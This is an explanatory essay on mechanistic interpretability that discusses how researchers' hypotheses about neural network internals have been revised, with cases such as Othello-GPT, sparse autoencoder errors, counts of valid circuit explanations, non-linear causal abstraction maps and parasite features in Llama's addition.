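There seems to be no systematic count of how often interpretability researchers have had to revise a claim, or how often the better account was one nobody had considered. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, and that useful criticisms and replications are scattered across forum posts, social media and private messages. They propose a shared platform for such results, which would make a count easier.

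The closest existing work is about other questions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of ten hand-picked papers had a section for these assumptions, and five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separately stating the assumptions that would justify it. A larger check of 30 papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it provides little evidence about the full texts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers often describe correlations in causal language. But whether a paper overstates a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

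*Mechanist* (2026) comes closer to retesting claims. It gives AI systems the main claims of 16 interpretability papers, but not the papers, and has them design and run experiments. The scores measure how well the systems do the experiments, so they can't be used to count how many of the claims are correct.

### Sorting the eight cases

Even without a count, a fixed rule can sort the eight cases. An error counts as inside the hypothesis class if changing the settings, training data or training objective could fix it, and as outside if someone had to propose a new variable, algorithm or form of structure. A case is unsettled if researchers don't yet know what the correct decomposition is, or whether the original one was wrong. For probes, the labels count as part of the hypothesis, because researchers train a probe to detect only the property they label.

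| Case | What researchers first considered | What corrected the error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Black, white and empty squares | A new variable (mine, yours, empty) | Outside |
| Group networks | Rotations and matrix multiplication | New algorithms using midpoints, cosets and ρ-sets | Outside |
| Curved features | One direction per feature | Features with several dimensions | Outside |
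| Absorption | SAE dictionaries | A dictionary of the same form, trained with a different loss | Inside |
| Hedging and L0 | SAE dictionaries | A dictionary of the same form, with a better width or L0 | Inside |
| Crosscoders | Crosscoder dictionaries | Shared latents, found with BatchTopK | Inside |
| Retraining and random controls | SAE dictionaries | No agreed replacement | Unsettled |
| Neurons | Unrelated concepts sharing a neuron | Possibly one broader concept | Unsettled |

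Othello-GPT is the most debatable of the three outside cases. If the hypothesis class included everything a linear probe can detect, this case would count as inside, and the totals would change from three outside and three inside to two outside and four inside.

For networks trained on group operations, the evidence against the earlier accounts is stronger than the evidence for their replacement, the ρ-set circuit, because that circuit explains only about half of the networks tested. The evidence for curved features is stronger for quantities such as the length of a line of text than for weekdays, which models may represent as seven separate states.

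Retraining and random controls show that something is wrong with many dictionaries, but they don't identify the problem. On planted data, some SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though those features were directions, which SAEs can represent. In a real network, retrained SAEs could also differ because the features aren't directions.

The cat-and-car neuron is hard to classify for another reason. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars share some subtle feature, and rejected the idea. If the neuron does detect a V shape, they considered the right kind of explanation but apparently did not think of that particular shape.

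Whether the true structure lay outside the hypotheses also depends on how many possibilities the hypotheses covered. An SAE can learn any of a great many decompositions. The researchers who studied Othello-GPT and the group networks started with only one or two specific hypotheses, which made it much more likely that the true structure lay outside them.

### Why three in eight is not a rate

We can't use the table to estimate how often the true structure lies outside the hypotheses, because somebody found a reason for doubt in all eight cases. The table leaves out correct decompositions, as well as errors that nobody noticed and so nobody recorded.

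Researchers may undercount errors outside the class, because they can often find an inside error by comparing methods they already have, while an outside error may go unnoticed until someone has a new idea. Suppose they have published 100 wrong decompositions, half with errors inside the class and half outside it. If they notice 30 of the inside errors but only 10 of the outside ones, 25% of the known errors will be outside, although the true figure is 50%. Publication could bias the figure in the other direction, because a new account of a famous network is more likely to become a paper than a latent fixed by changing a penalty.

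The philosopher Kyle Stanford goes further, arguing from the history of science that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives to their fundamental theories. Scientists often settle on a theory by ruling out the rivals they can think of. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of other theories that fitted their evidence about as well, including ones that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that particles from all over a parent's body collect in its reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material. A common objection, defended by the philosopher Michael Devitt, is that scientific methods have improved, so earlier failures are a poor guide to the present.

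Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Darwin because they can observe and change every activation in a model. This lets them test a new hypothesis quickly, but they still have to think of it. The first Othello-GPT researchers had the same access as those who later corrected them, but didn't think of the right hypothesis.

### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Every SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained, and researchers can measure that part as evidence even when they don't suspect any particular latent. The unexplained part is often large. For example, the SAEs in the Matryoshka comparison missed 28–30% of the variance.

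Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the errors of 329 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map *B* that predicts the error from the original activation. This splits the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

Here *Bx* is the linear error, the part that the map can predict, and *r* is the rest, called the nonlinear error. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The size of the error was even more predictable, with a linear probe explaining roughly 80–95% of the variance in its squared length in most layers.

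If an SAE were missing features, a linear map could predict the resulting error from the activation. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the SAE has a latent only for the first coordinate. The error is (0, 1), and a linear map that keeps the second coordinate and drops the first predicts it perfectly. A wider SAE could remove this error by adding a latent for the second coordinate.

The predicted errors had a cosine similarity of around 0.5 with the activations. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if the map had instead been correcting for this shrinkage, the similarity would have been close to 1.

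The nonlinear error is more worrying because, in the middle layers, it stayed about the same as the SAEs got wider at fixed L0. If that trend continues, adding latents will not remove the error. In other layers it fell somewhat with width, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error. The new SAEs left 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% of the linear error, and the latents for the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. Adding either part back to the reconstruction, however, improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

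The nonlinear error could be a sign of structure outside the class, but some of it may come from choosing the wrong L0, since it fell when L0 increased. A weak encoder is a less likely cause, because using a better method to choose the latents' strengths reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. That test kept the old dictionary, so a better dictionary of the same form might still reduce the nonlinear error.

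Researchers also can't tell from the leftover error alone what structure an SAE missed. Suppose an SAE leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4) on some input. This could be one missing feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0.5, two missing features along the axes with strengths 0.3 and 0.4, or a point on a circle of radius 0.5. Errors on many inputs would help separate these possibilities, but researchers would need to know which shapes to look for. There may also be no shape to find, since *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggested that activations may contain something closer to random noise.

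### Counting the explanations that fit

Even if the hypothesis class contains the true explanation, the usual tests may not single it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass these tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

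There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

If both inputs are 1, the two bracketed steps both give 1 in the top formula and 0 in the bottom one, but the final answer is 0 with either formula. To explain the network, researchers have to identify which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. First, they tried every circuit in the network, kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and looked for consistent ways to interpret their neurons as logic gates. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Second, they took two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that could store each one's intermediate values. To test a match, they copied those neurons' values from a run on one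 input into a run on another and checked that the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match with an algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time.

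XOR may overstate the problem, because its four input combinations put few constraints on an explanation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations. But when the researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count every valid explanation for a language model, which has many more inputs to constrain an explanation but also many more neurons to build one from.

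Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. A stricter test of a network can likewise rule out explanations. For example, simpler interventions had failed to separate the ρ-set account of group networks from the coset account, but a proof-based test later gave some guarantees for the ρ-set account.

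### When the class includes everything

A researcher who suspects that the true structure is outside the class of hypotheses can widen the class. But a wide enough class will contain an explanation that fits no matter what the network is doing.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) showed this for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the left pair matches. If the left pair is two circles and the right pair is a star and a moon, the answer is no. Researchers then run the network on another input, whose left pair doesn't match, and copy the part of the activation that supposedly stores this fact into the first run. If the network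 uses the algorithm, its answer should change to yes, because it now treats both pairs as mismatched.

The fact may not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They usually allow only rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm will match any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

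The reason is roughly that an activation that is unique to one input identifies that input. An unrestricted map can therefore act as a lookup table and perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can set the chosen coordinates to whatever values the algorithm requires, and turn each edited set of coordinates back into an activation that gives the required answer.

The problem also arises in practice. The researchers used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. Using a flexible map, they matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy to language models that had random weights. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond what the theorem covers. A rotation gave a near-perfect match only after the model was fully trained.

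Such a map can still be hard to learn in practice. For one algorithm in the object-matching task, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a flexible map, probably because the map was too small. But when a flexible map does fit, the fit alone isn't evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

The corrections in the earlier cases needed much smaller changes. Linear probes could read the new Othello variable, and the weekday circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. This gives some support for keeping the maps linear, but less than it seems, because most researchers have looked only for variables stored linearly.

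### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, even when the match depends on a very complicated map. Researchers can still use the map to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also let researchers predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. For example, a child who has learned a general rule for comparing a pair of shapes with a pair of faces should also be able to apply it to a pair of arrows, while a lookup table made from shapes and faces would have no entry for arrows.

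Restricting the map can help for the same reason. A match is more likely to hold on new inputs if the map extracts information in a way the network itself does, which is part of the case for linear maps.

An experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports this reply. The flexible map worked when the test sentences used names from the training sentences, but failed when the names were new.

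However, a false match can pass even when the map is linear and the prompts are new. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found one in Llama 3.1 8B's two-digit addition. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1 to the tens. If the model does this too, replacing "carry" with "don't carry" should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation and found a direction that reliably had this effect on problems they hadn't used for training.

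The direction could work even if the model never uses a carry. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the ones digits sum to more than 9 and −1 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. A second coordinate is normally 0, and later layers add 10 to the answer if it is 1 and subtract 10 if it is −1. The activation is then (1, 0) for 27 + 64 and (−1, 0) for a problem without a carry, such as 18 + 11.

The researcher copies the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the second problem to the first. The two activations differ by (−2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (−1, −1). Adding it to (1, 0) gives (0, −1), so the answer falls by 10, as the carry hypothesis predicts. The intervention has connected two coordinates that the model keeps separate, and the researchers call the result a parasite feature.

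An ablation test in Llama suggests that the true structure lay outside the hypotheses. Removing the plane that contained the supposed carry feature reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't need the plane, but it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

The researchers also moved activations around the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. They compared this with grammatical number (whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural), a feature that the model Pythia-1B does use. For that feature, the sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms.

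Researchers can also look for the inputs on which a hypothesis fails, instead of averaging over all inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) divides inputs into groups by how they respond to interventions, and finds groups where a proposed algorithm works almost perfectly. In a toy logic task, this helped the researchers improve the algorithm step by step. But the method needs a task and a candidate algorithm to start from, and using it to discover hypotheses in more realistic settings is still future work.
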